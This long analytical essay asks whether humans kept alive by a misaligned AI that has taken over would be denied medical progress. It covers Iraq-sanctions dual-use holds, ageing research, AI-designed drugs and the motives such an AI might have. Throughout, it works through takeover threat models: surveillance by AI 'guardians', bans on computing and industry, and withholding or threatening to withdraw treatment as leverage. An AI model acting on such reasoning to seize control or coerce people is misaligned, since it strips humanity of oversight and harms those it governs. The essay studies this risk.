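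The holds were only one cause. The report also attributes vaccine shortages to late orders, irregular deliveries and products that failed quality tests. Some advanced equipment did arrive, including 134 refrigerated trucks and MRI scanners that each served about 70 patients a week. According to the government's preliminary figures, two polio campaigns each reached more than 95% of the 4.2 million children they targeted. Vaccination campaigns depend more on cold storage and organised staff than on computers.

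Hospitals also suffered when other services did. Sevan (2000) told the Security Council in *Introductory statement* that 45% of telecommunications contracts, by value, were on hold, along with 34% in electricity and 20% in water and sanitation. A dominant AI that exempted hospitals from a computer ban could still harm them in the same way by taking away the computers that run the power grid.

For years people believed that the sanctions on Iraq had killed an enormous number of children. In 1999 the UN children's agency, Unicef, surveyed 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq with the help of Saddam Hussein's government. The results suggested that deaths among children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said half a million fewer children would have died if the decline in child deaths during the 1980s had continued.

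That rise was largely fictitious. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compare the survey with three later ones, from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three found a rate of around 40 per 1,000 for the late 1990s and only a slight increase after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. They still think that the sanctions greatly reduced imports of food and medicine, but that food rationing and the government's growing skill at evading the controls softened the effects.

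The correction makes a harsh import ban look much less deadly for young children, as long as they have food and basic vaccines. It is weaker evidence about older people, because clean water, nutrition and immunisation are what mainly protect a child under five, while someone with heart failure or cancer needs a steady supply of drugs and equipment.

Some of the suspicion behind the holds was justified. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Daura Foot and Mouth Disease Vaccine Facility* records that Iraq's weapons programme took over an animal vaccine plant in 1990 and made thousands of litres of botulinum toxin there. According to the Iraqi government's account in *Tracking Inspections* (2002), UN inspectors destroyed the plant's production lines in 1996 and ended its output of vaccine. If people used one hospital's computers to train a rival AI, a dominant AI might similarly take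 computers away from every hospital.

Other suspicions were far-fetched. Atropine is commonly used in surgery, but it is also an antidote to nerve gas. The Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised* describes American fears that Iraq wanted it for chemical warfare. Gordon writes that the United States repeatedly stopped Iraq from importing it, fearing that soldiers might inject themselves with it in battle.

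### Whether better monitoring would do less damage

Closer monitoring did loosen the controls on Iraq. According to Sevan, by December 2000 it had helped win approval for 554 contracts worth about $1 billion, on condition that observers checked how Iraq used the goods. UN News' *Iraq* reported that the committee approved four contracts for human vaccines on the same condition in June 2001.

A larger change came in May 2002, when the Security Council reversed the usual presumption against dual-use goods. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq, Extends 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002) sets out the new procedure. Experts had ten working days to check each contract against a list of dual-use goods, and if they did not respond in time, the contract went ahead. If they found a listed item, the committee reviewed it while the rest of the order could proceed.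 Before the change, a contract could wait for years because nobody had finished examining it.

Gordon reports that goods worth $5.5 billion were still on hold that summer, and that UN staff quickly released most of them after taking over the process. In October, UN News (2002) reported that nearly 6,000 kinds of humanitarian supplies, including basic medicines, no longer needed a prior check by weapons inspectors. By the sanctions committee's own account (United Nations, 2003), the new system made humanitarian goods easier to supply and strengthened control over dual-use goods. If so, more selective enforcement helped patients without weakening security.

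A dominant AI could monitor people much more closely than the UN did in Iraq. The UN had posts for 158 international observers there, or about one for every 150,000 people. An AI with ten guardians for each person would have 1.5 million times as many per person. The guardians could watch what each hospital computer was doing, so the AI would not need to ban the computers to prevent misuse. They would also be unlikely to mistake other equipment for a cyclotron. An AI that had only just taken over would not have the resources for so many guardians, and its early rules might be as crude as those of the UN committee.

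Good information would not be enough to get harmless goods approved. Gordon writes that the United States went on blocking goods after weapons inspectors had judged them harmless. The UN's 2001 report describes a similar dispute over 207 contracts, worth $429 million, which its experts said contained nothing on the control list, but the committee disagreed. In Gordon's view, the United States and Britain wanted to do as much damage as possible in order to weaken Saddam Hussein. A dominant AI would have no such government to bring down, but if it didn't care whether hospitals worked, it might not bother to allow a computer it knew was harmless.

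An AI that cared a little about people could easily protect existing treatments. The computer in a CT scanner does the same calculation for every patient and doesn't need to communicate with other machines. If the AI controlled the chip factories, it could make chips that did only that calculation. Research would be harder to exempt, because scientists have to write new programs, and somebody would have to check what each one was for.

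## Whether people could still defeat ageing under a ban

From about the age of 30, a person's chance of dying within a year roughly doubles every eight years, so the risk at 80 is about 76 times the risk at 30. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825. Medicine has lowered the risk at almost every age without slowing the doubling much. To defeat ageing, people would have to slow the doubling drastically, stop it, or repeatedly reverse it.

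### Why curing diseases adds so few years

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that ordinary medicine can add few more years to life expectancy. He explains in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that a cure for cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years, and a cure for heart disease by about 4.5. Curing every fatal disease at once would raise it to about 90.

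The doubling explains why these gains are so small. A cure that removes the same share of deaths at every age sets a person's risk back by a few years:

*years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 ÷ share of deaths that remain)*

Cancer caused about 22% of American deaths in the 1980s. Curing it would have left 78% of the risk of death, which works out to a gain of 2.9 years, close to Olshansky's figure. Most people who escaped cancer in old age would soon have died of something else, because their other risks were doubling too. Slowing ageing would do far more. If the risk of death doubled every ten years instead of every eight from the age of 30, a person would be about 92 before facing the risk that an 80-year-old faces now.

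In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues tested the argument on recent data from Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very high life expectancy. They defined "radical" life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years every year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that gains had slowed markedly since 1990 and that no population was keeping up that pace. On average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would live to 100. Even in Hong Kong, which did best, the figures were 12.8% and 4.4%. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% fall in their death rates.

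In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) doubt that people have reached a limit to the human lifespan. They compared 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. The average yearly gain in life expectancy fell by about half, but in the leading tenth of regions the gain held nearly steady, at roughly 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. The slowdown elsewhere came mainly from deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which a limit to lifespan would not easily explain.

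This is only a partial reply. Bonnet and colleagues picked the leading regions afresh each year, and the regions that led in the 1990s did slow later. A gain of 2.5 months a year is also below Olshansky's threshold. If that gain lasted another 60 years, it would add about 12 years to men's lives, and the slower gain for women would add seven or eight.

Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation for research on life extension, accepts the data in the 2024 paper by Olshansky and his colleagues but says it gives no reason to think a breakthrough against ageing is implausible. They allow for one, and Olshansky considers ageing modifiable. In *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, a discussion held by the American Federation for Aging Research, the biologist Steven Austad pointed out that a mouse of two and a half years used to count as very old. Scientists can now make mice live to four and a half with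 drugs, diets and genetic changes.

So both sides expect only modest gains unless somebody finds a treatment for ageing itself. De Grey expects no more than a decade. Spared humans would lose part of that decade if a ban only slowed ordinary medicine, but they could lose far more years if it prevented a treatment for ageing.

### The best results so far

Rapamycin has the longest record of any drug for ageing. A soil bacterium from Easter Island makes it, and doctors give it to transplant patients to suppress the immune system. It blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes cell growth when food is plentiful. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, counts more than a dozen research groups that have tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and describes its results as the most reproducible of any drug of its kind.

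In the first large study, in 2009, mice began taking rapamycin at 20 months, well into old age. Median lifespan rose by 13% in females and 9% in males. Later, higher doses started at nine months of age raised it by 26% in females and 23% in males. The largest figure in Lamming's list, 43%, is misleading because the untreated males in that study had a median lifespan of only 509 days. The treated males reached about 730 days, which is less than untreated mice lived in most other studies.

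The other leading approach is *partial reprogramming*. As cells age, the chemical tags that control which genes they use drift out of place. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four proteins that return an adult cell to an embryonic state. A cell that returns fully to that state is no longer a skin or nerve cell, and it may form a tumour. In partial reprogramming, scientists switch the proteins on briefly, hoping to restore the tags while the cell remains the same type.

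In *Toward actionable interventions in human aging (12th ARDD meeting, 2025)*, Dekan, Lore and colleagues (2026) describe several animal experiments. A single pulse of reprogramming early in life gave mice with a premature-ageing disease 15% more healthy life, but the same treatment failed late in life. Another team reprogrammed aged kidneys outside the body and transplanted them into rats.

| Treatment | Animals | Result |
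|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin from 20 months | Mice | Median lifespan up 13% in females, 9% in males |
| Rapamycin at a higher dose from 9 months | Mice | Up 26% in females, 23% in males |
| Rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib | Mice | Up 35% in females, 27% in males |
| Rapamycin from middle age | 66 marmosets, some of them untreated | Lifespan up about 15% (preliminary) |
| One early pulse of reprogramming | Mice that age prematurely | 15% more healthy life |

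The marmosets are the most encouraging of these because they are primates. A three-year trial in 158 pet dogs has no results yet.

Human trials are much less advanced. Life Biosciences (2026) began the first test of partial reprogramming in people in June. Its co-founder David Sinclair believes that ageing comes largely from lost information and not from irreversible damage. In the trial, doctors inject a harmless virus into the eye. It carries the genes for three of Yamanaka's four proteins, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic.

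In October, Life Biosciences announced results from the first three patients, all with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells linking the eye to the brain. After 56 days none had suffered a serious side effect, and two did better on a standard test of their field of vision. In both, sensitivity to light had improved by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points tested. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) describes the result as "early signs of improved vision". They are only early signs, because there was no untreated group and people often do better on this test with practice. The company will now try three times the dose.

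Other candidates include senolytics, which kill worn-out cells that no longer divide but inflame their neighbours. According to *Inflammaging*, frail older people who took them in pilot trials had less inflammation, walked faster and grew stronger. A low daily dose of rapamycin improved several measures of heart function in older men, but it did not change the signs of Alzheimer's disease in people with mild memory problems, probably because no detectable amount reached the fluid around the brain. Rapamycin can also raise blood sugar and weaken defences against infection. No drug has yet slowed ageing in a large human trial.

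### How much of the work depends on AI

Researchers developed rapamycin without AI, and Yamanaka's discovery needed only modest computing. His team used gene databases to help choose 24 candidates, then left them out one at a time to see which mattered. Newer projects depend much more on AI.

In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences announced that an AI had redesigned two of Yamanaka's four proteins. The natural versions typically convert fewer than one cell in a thousand into stem cells over about three weeks. The researchers took a small version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, trained it further on proteins, and used it to generate new versions of SOX2, one of the four. More than 30% of the new versions worked better than the natural protein, although they differed from it at more than 100 of its 317 positions on average. The best redesigned proteins raised the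 levels of stem-cell markers more than 50-fold.

All this happened in laboratory dishes. Proteins that push cells more forcefully towards the embryonic state might also make partial reprogramming riskier, because doctors have to stop before the cells reach that state. But people could not realistically search by hand among versions so different from the natural protein. A ban that spared specialised tools such as AlphaFold might still forbid this one, because it began as a general-purpose model.

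Rentosertib has gone further. Insilico Medicine designed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and can kill within a few years. One AI system searched health records, blood tests and scientific papers for a protein worth blocking, and picked an enzyme called TNIK. Another generated molecules to fit it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug for formal safety tests. Insilico then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers.

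*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a later trial in China, in which 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial is promising, but with about 18 people in each group, it cannot settle whether the drug works.

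Insilico also looked for an effect on ageing. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 of the patients. The analysis used six *ageing clocks*, computer models that estimate a person's age or health risks from a blood sample. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, found it notable that the estimates from six independent clocks moved in broadly the same direction.

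Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* reports that the four clocks trained to guess age fell by about three years within four weeks at the highest dose, while the two trained to predict illness and death barely changed. Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows* reports a fall in all six over 12 weeks. Both accounts can be right if the fall in the illness and death clocks was too small to distinguish from chance.

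The two risk clocks probably deserve more weight. A Yale review of 51 studies of treatments for ageing, also described in Hindustan Times, found that risk clocks respond reliably to real changes in the body, while age clocks move in no clear direction. The patients' blood might also have looked younger only because their lungs were healing. So rentosertib is good evidence that AI can speed up drug design, but it does little to show that anyone has used AI to slow human ageing.

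AI also helps to choose old drugs. Dekan and colleagues describe a laboratory that worked out how nerve cells age in tiny worms, then used that pattern in a computer search for approved drugs that might protect nerve cells.

An AI-only ban would stop general-purpose models from redesigning proteins and would slow projects like rentosertib. Under a computing cap, a laboratory could still run ageing clocks, since a desktop can easily handle a few thousand measurements from each patient. Even under a computer ban, scientists could still use the method that produced the rapamycin results. To find out whether a drug extends the life of mice, they need cages, food, a control group and a notebook to record the deaths. They could test dozens of drugs this way every few years, but would have to choose them largely by guesswork.

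### What computing cannot speed up

A lifespan experiment lasts until the animals die. If mice start a drug at nine months old and half of them are still alive at 27 months, scientists must wait at least a year and a half to learn the median lifespan. Experiments on dogs take several years.

People take longer still. Suppose that 2% of the untreated volunteers in a trial die each year, a typical rate at around 70, and that a drug reduces their death rate by a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, researchers need about 630 deaths:

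*deaths needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630*

Here 1.96 reflects the usual standard for ruling out chance, and 0.84 reflects the 80%. To see that many deaths, researchers would have to follow about 7,300 people for five years. With nearly 18,000 people they could finish in two years, but they might miss harm that took longer to appear. Doctors in the eye trial, for example, will watch for cancer and other late effects for five years, as The News International's *Can aging be reversed?* reports.

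A reliable ageing clock would shorten such trials, because researchers could measure the clock instead of waiting for deaths. But to prove a clock reliable, researchers must first show, in a long trial, that people live longer when a drug turns back their clocks. Some early work is also still missing. The protocol for *REPROGRAM*, a three-week trial of three possible anti-ageing treatments in 60 people aged 70 or over, says that too few studies have examined how such drugs work in healthy older adults.

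AI could still save time by reducing the number of trials that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers would need an average of five attempts per success instead of ten. A ban on AI would therefore prolong the search, even though it wouldn't lengthen any single trial.

### Which biology an AI would treat as strategic

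People could not use drugs that slow ageing, reprogrammed eye cells or senolytics to design a chip or train a rival AI. At most, longer lives would preserve some dangerous skills. The engineers who ran chip factories before the takeover would otherwise be dead within about 70 years, and some of what they know is not in any manual. An AI that controlled the factories would have little reason to worry about this.

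The brain is harder to treat than other organs because nobody can replace it without replacing the person. Surgeons can replace a failing kidney, and scientists may one day rejuvenate a kidney outside the body before it is transplanted, but any cure for ageing must repair the brain where it is. About a third of Americans aged 85 or over have Alzheimer's disease, so people with youthful hearts and untreated brains might live to 110 and spend their last 20 years with dementia. The tools for studying the ageing brain also overlap with tools that could help to produce a rival to the AI.

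| Research | How it could help produce a rival | What it offers research on ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the brain's wiring | Supplies the data for a brain emulation | Shows which connections fail with age |
| Brain implants | Could link people closely to computers | Treat Parkinson's disease and paralysis |
| Genetics of intelligence | Could produce abler researchers | Uses the same databases as the genetics of dementia |
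| Lab-grown brain tissue | Might one day compute without chips | Lets scientists test drugs on human neurons |

An AI that looked closely could separate most of these uses by their scale. In 2024, scientists at Harvard and Google published a 1,400-terabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so mapping it in the same detail would fill roughly 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. A scientist studying Alzheimer's disease can learn a great deal from a few cubic millimetres, so the AI could allow maps of small samples but forbid the storage needed for a whole brain.

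Brain implants would be easy to permit under a cap on computing power, because an implant gives its user no more power than the computer it connects to. A device that steadies the tremor of Parkinson's disease needs only a very simple computer. Lab-grown tissue is an even smaller threat for now. In 2022 researchers taught about 800,000 neurons in a dish to play the video game Pong, but the neurons played poorly and needed an ordinary computer to run the game.

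Genetic research is the hardest to divide into allowed and banned parts. Anyone with the large DNA databases used to study dementia and the volunteers' intelligence test scores could look for genes that affect intelligence, then choose embryos that carry them. The gains would be small at first. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of about ten embryos would add roughly 2.5 IQ points with the genetic knowledge of the time. An AI could ban the selection of embryos for intelligence and leave the databases alone, but it would have to trust its guardians to notice a clinic that lied about what it was selecting for.

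A crude ban would not make these distinctions. If the AI forbade all detailed study of the brain, people might still slow ageing in the rest of the body, but they probably would not defeat ageing itself.

### Who would live to see a delayed therapy

Even a ceiling that only slowed research could affect who lived long enough to benefit from a therapy that defeated ageing. No one knows when such a therapy would arrive, if ever, so the dates below are only illustrative.

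In 30 years, the survivors of today's population will be everyone aged 30 or over, since anyone younger will have been born after today. The first two rows use rounded figures from the United Nations' 2024 population projections, which include the UN's forecasts of death rates. A little over 8.2 billion people are alive today.

| Illustrative date of the therapy | Minimum age of today's survivors | Survivors | Share of people alive today |
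|---|---|---|---|
| 2056, in 30 years | 30 | 6.1 billion | About 74% |
| 2086, in 60 years | 60 | 2.9 billion | About 35% |
| 2126, in 100 years | 100 | About 10 million | About 0.1% |

The UN's projections stop at 2100, so the last row is a cruder estimate. It assumes that about 3.5% of today's babies reach 100, the average of Olshansky's figures for girls and boys, and adds a few slightly older children. Since Olshansky's figures come from places where people live unusually long, 10 million may be too high.

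If a ban halved the pace of research, a therapy due in 2056 would arrive in 2086, and about 3.2 billion people who would have been alive in 2056 would die before it came. Even a ten-year delay, to 2066, would bring it too late for roughly 900 million people, most of them middle-aged now. Someone who is 50 today would be 80 in 2056 and 90 in 2066.

These figures leave out deaths in the takeover, which Greenblatt expects to kill about half of humanity, so they are better read as shares of the survivors. They also assume that medicine keeps improving slowly, but under a computer ban more people would die before each date. Even people who live until the therapy arrives might be too old to benefit, since the single pulse of reprogramming did nothing for mice that received it late in life.

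On the other hand, the first therapy would not have to be a complete cure. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) agrees with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, that a modest success would encourage scientists to go much further. The title refers to the point at which research adds more than a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. Anyone healthy enough to benefit from the first therapy could then hope to live until the next.

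This makes the pace of research even more important. Suppose the first therapy gives an 80-year-old 15 extra years of life and a better one follows ten years later. That person lives to receive both. If a ban doesn't delay the first therapy but doubles the wait for the second to 20 years, they will probably die before it arrives.

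## Whether the AI would supply cures itself

A dominant AI that banned human research could still do the research itself and give people *finished cures*, treatments that come without the knowledge or tools that produced them. The ban would leave people to die at the usual ages only if the AI also withheld treatment. With finished cures, people could live under an industrial ban, with no electronics and very little science, and still be healthier than anyone alive today.

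*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) predicts that a superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and restore old people's youthful vigour, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. The paper describes an AI that helps people, but a misaligned one could have the same abilities.

*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* doubts that progress in biology would come so easily. Developers could improve image and text generators quickly because they could see at once whether the output was good, whereas a treatment's effects on the human body take years to appear. In a similar online argument, someone asked what biomedical researchers would expect from billions of minds more capable than the best scientists in history, thinking for centuries of subjective time and running billions of animal experiments.

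A dominant AI that watched everybody would also have better medical data than any laboratory has had. In the earlier example of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, researchers needed about 630 deaths to detect the benefit. With 420,000 volunteers aged around 70, they would see that many in a month. A harm that takes 20 years to appear would still go undetected until then, unless the AI could predict it. A comment on *The costs of caution* suggests that AI might find very reliable ways to verify drugs without human trials, and gives the hypothetical example of a cure for cancer arriving in 2040 instead of 2200.

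Many treatments also depend on industry. A sceptic in another discussion pointed out that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI machines for everyone, because the machines depend on large plants that liquefy helium. Under an industrial ban, the AI would have to run such plants itself. A newly dominant AI would have more urgent uses for its factories and computers, so people might wait years or decades even for cures it meant to supply.

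### What a cure would give away

Chemists can work out the structure of the molecule in a pill, which is how manufacturers copy each other's drugs. The AI would have to assume that people would analyse whatever it gave them if they still had the instruments.

A molecule's structure reveals very little about how anyone found it, or even about what it does. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971. If people discovered how a pill for ageing worked, they would learn something about cells, but that wouldn't teach them anything about computer chips.

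A programmable therapy is riskier. Messenger-RNA vaccines carry instructions that cells follow to make a protein, and someone who could write new instructions could use the same delivery system to make a different protein. In 2021 scientists at Stanford recovered the instructions in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines from drops left in used vials. Pfizer's are about 4,300 letters long, or roughly a kilobyte. A large open-weight AI model takes up about a billion times as much, so nobody could get a rival AI from a vaccine's instructions.

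People could also use the delivery system to make toxins or viruses, or to try to make themselves more intelligent, but neither would be much of a threat to a mature AI. A much more advanced therapy might be more of a threat. It might direct cells to build complicated structures, and people could perhaps use it to make precise components without the factories that the AI had closed. An AI that had banned industry would have good reason to keep that therapy to itself.

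Microscopic machines that repaired the body from inside would reveal the most technology, because they would contain tiny computers and motors. People could copy them only if they had suitable factories. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart and flew a copy in 1947, which they could build because they already had an aircraft industry. People could do almost nothing with a captured repair machine under an industrial ban, but they might learn from it how to make better chips if the ban covered only AI.

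| Treatment | What people could learn from it | How the AI could limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | The structure of one molecule | It would rarely need to |
| Messenger-RNA or gene therapy | The instructions, and perhaps how to replace them | Design a delivery system that works with only one set of instructions |
| Microscopic repair machine | How to build very small computers and motors | Make the machine dissolve after use |
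| Any treatment in a clinic run by the AI | Whatever remains in the patient's body | Guard the clinic and keep the equipment |

The AI's clinic would solve most of the problem, because patients could go in with dementia and come out well without seeing the equipment. But they would depend on the AI, since they could not make the treatment themselves if it closed the clinic.

### The price of health and the price of survival

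Leakage is therefore a reason to withhold some technologies, but seldom a reason to leave a disease untreated. The main objection to the forecast of stagnation is that the AI may also have a reason to supply cures itself. If it gives up resources to spare people, it must care about them slightly, receive something for keeping them, or find them useful. If it cares about their welfare, curing them would take very little beyond what it already gives up to spare them.

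In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman wrote that the AI police who watched people could also staff a "human habitat/retirement home". Suppose that, in addition to its guardians, the AI gave each of 8.2 billion people a doctor that drew 1 kilowatt, and used another kilowatt per person for medical research and manufacturing:

*8.2 billion people × 2,000 watts ≈ 16 terawatts*

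*16 terawatts ÷ the Sun's output ≈ 1 part in 23 trillion*

This is a fifth of the power that ten guardians per person would use. In Paul Christiano's comparison, it would be like all of humanity spending about $4 a year. The 2-kilowatt figure is invented, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off. Sixteen terawatts is more than four times the world's current electricity use, so an early AI would notice the power use, but a later one would not.

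Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that left a gap in a shell of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would give up about 0.45 billionths of the energy it could collect. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as the doctors would use. An AI that left the gap but withheld the doctors would resemble someone who spends $10,000 a year keeping a horse but refuses to buy it a $1 worming tablet.

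The AI would supply a cure when:

*value it places on people's health > cost of the cure + extra risk × what the AI stands to lose*

An AI that gave up a trillionth of its resources to let people live, the bottom of Christiano's range, would also supply the doctors if it valued people's health at least a twenty-third as much as their survival. At the top of his range, a 23,000th would be enough. The extra risk could matter more than the power the doctors would use. If a therapy raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a trillion, the expected loss would be 23 times the resources needed for all the doctors. So a cautious AI might supply plenty of pills but refuse to hand over anything programmable.

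This argument depends on the assumption that a small amount of caring works like a small budget. The commenter who compared humans with the apples that a peach-lover never buys rejected that assumption. By the commenter's reasoning, an AI might compare each doctor with the best alternative use of 2 kilowatts and choose the alternative every time, however rich it became.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources regardless. If that share were a billionth and the AI used the Sun's whole output, people would have about 46 megawatts each, or 23,000 times what the doctors needed. He also thinks that giving humans an entire star some decades after the takeover would be a negligible loss to the AI compared with the early delay involved in keeping them alive.

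The apple argument gives more reason to expect extinction than stagnation. An AI that always chose its favourite use of resources would probably not have spared people. The argument supports expecting stagnation only if the AI spared them for some reason other than a wish to benefit them, such as a rule against killing.

Supplying cures could also benefit an AI that cared nothing for people. Someone who expected to live for centuries under its care would have much to lose by helping a rival, and the AI could threaten to stop the treatment. Suppose a technological ceiling had already reduced the threat from humans to one in a billion. Providing medicine would still be worth the resources if it reduced the remaining threat by one part in 23,000. It might not do even that, because a few determined people could be enough to build a rival, and better medicine would keep alive the engineers who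 remembered how to make chips. But an AI worried enough to forbid computers would at least have a reason to consider using medicine to win people's loyalty.

### Motives that cover survival but not health

Medicine would stagnate, then, only if the AI's reason for letting people live did not extend to how long or how well they live. The simplest such reason is a rule against killing. People commonly think it much worse to kill a stranger than to let one die, and an AI trained on human writing might learn the same distinction. Greenblatt's example of people who would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy describes a scruple about killing, which someone could have without wanting to provide medical care.

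A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought AIs with messy values, formed partly by human culture, would probably respect the boundaries of other beings. In the commenter's view, such an AI would not create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those who already existed. It might leave them only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe, with no prospect of growth.

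An AI that respected people's boundaries could offer medicine, since treating a willing patient violates nothing, but it wouldn't have to. Withholding medicine is harder to defend if the AI also bans advanced technology, because an AI that closes a cancer laboratory is no longer leaving people alone and shares responsibility for deaths the laboratory would have prevented. American law makes a similar distinction. The government has no general duty to treat its citizens, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Estelle v. Gamble* that prisons must not be deliberately indifferent to inmates' serious medical needs, because inmates cannot go elsewhere. An AI that had learned the rule against killing may or may not have also learned a duty to care for people it prevents from getting care elsewhere.

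Alternatively, the AI might want to keep humans as they are, much as conservationists want to keep a wilderness. In the winter of 1981–82 an eye infection spread among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park. Blinded sheep starved or fell from cliffs, and more than half the herd died. Park officials valued the sheep but did not intervene, because they thought natural diseases should run their course. An AI that valued humans might likewise leave old age untreated because it considered aging natural.

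Conservationists sometimes intervene. Vets treat wild mountain gorillas, of which only about a thousand remain, when an illness or injury threatens their lives. By analogy, an AI might be more willing to treat a thousand people in a space station than eight billion on Earth. Humans, unlike sheep, can also ask for treatment. To refuse, the AI would have to value their natural condition more than their own opinion of it, yet still be willing to take away their computers. An AI could have these preferences, but they are rather specific.

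*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* instead compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People who came across one would probably not want it to die out or be treated badly, provided that helping was completely safe and took trivial resources. A real female octopus usually stops eating after she lays her eggs and dies soon after they hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky reported that females lived months longer if he removed a pair of small glands near their eyes. If intelligent octopuses asked for that operation, it is hard to imagine that nobody would provide it. If they had recently built a superintelligence, safety would be a separate concern, but the operation would not help them build another.

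### What a bargain would pay for

An AI might also spare people as part of a trade with someone who wanted them spared. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt guessed, without much confidence, that 60% of an AI's likely willingness to spare people came from trade and 40% from kindness. Whether people got medical care could therefore depend on the terms of the trade.

The other party might be aliens who wanted living humans, or a human civilisation that had kept control of its own AI in some other part of reality. Christiano suggests that such a civilisation could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believed it had won, and reward the AI if it behaved kindly. An AI that suspected it was in one of these tests would be taking a foolish risk if it let people die of diseases it could cure, because the humans who designed the test would be unlikely to regard that as kind.

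The commenter who asked Greenblatt about trade and kindness also argued that anyone who paid extra to keep people alive, rather than have their minds stored in a computer, would probably also care about their standard of living. This seems right for a buyer who sympathised with people, and adding healthcare to the deal would raise the price very little.

Other buyers, such as collectors, might care only that the species survived. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, which would not require hospitals. A comment by the *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* author describes an option that preserves even less, in which a superintelligence lets everyone now alive die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

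An AI could also have its own uses for the species. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that the AI should spare the biosphere because it will know much more later and may regret having destroyed it. It adds that resurrecting humanity would probably take a lot of resources and that the resurrected humans would trust the AI less. Keeping the option open requires a healthy breeding population, but it doesn't require anyone to live to 100. If the AI wanted to study how humans live without help, curing them would interfere with the study.

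*Message to Any Future AI*, another appeal of this kind, raises the possibility that benevolence would help most advanced AIs achieve their other goals. If the benefit came from a reputation for kindness, letting people die of curable diseases would hurt that reputation. If it came from being able to show living humans to another party on request, their health would matter only as far as that party checked it.

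### Neglect

The AI might never get round to supplying cures. People who are not cruel let strangers die for lack of cheap help all the time. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children, although a bed net costs only a few dollars. The world spends about $4 billion a year fighting it, less than half of what the World Health Organization says is necessary. Very few people in rich countries would agree to kill those children, so this is a real example of a motive that stops people from killing but doesn't lead them to provide health care.

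The shortfall is about a twenty-thousandth of the world's yearly output. That is roughly a billion times the share that the 16 terawatts would be for an AI with the Sun's whole output. People's failure to give up the larger share shows that someone can have the means to help, mildly want to help and still not do so, though it doesn't prove that an AI would refuse to give up the smaller one.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that being nice to people would take more than energy, because the AI would have to allow for them in every plan it made. This is more convincing for an AI that has no other dealings with humans, since one that polices people already has to model them closely. If it had ten guardians for every person, it would know who had a tumour and would only need to let the guardians treat it.

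An AI that relied on a crude ban would know much less. It might destroy the electronics industry, leave a few satellites to watch for smoke and lights, and turn its attention to other stars. People would then face the strictest limits on technology and get the least help. These would tend to go together because both come from an AI that doesn't want to spend any effort on people.

### Help, or help with alterations

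One respondent to the December 2025 poll on AI doom wrote that even if people lost control of AI, it would probably help them quickly solve problems such as poverty, factory farming and ageing. The respondent gave no detailed argument, but the conclusion follows naturally if the AI has any ordinary kindness, because providing cures would take it little effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to have ordinary kindness. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI with drives a little like curiosity and conservationism. It might preserve humanity, but only after editing people to suit its own taste, just as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could. They also imagine an AI that grants people's wishes without guidance, so that all but the most careful people ruin their minds or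 lives. The AI doesn't withhold medicine in either example, and the harm comes from how it uses its power over people's bodies and minds.

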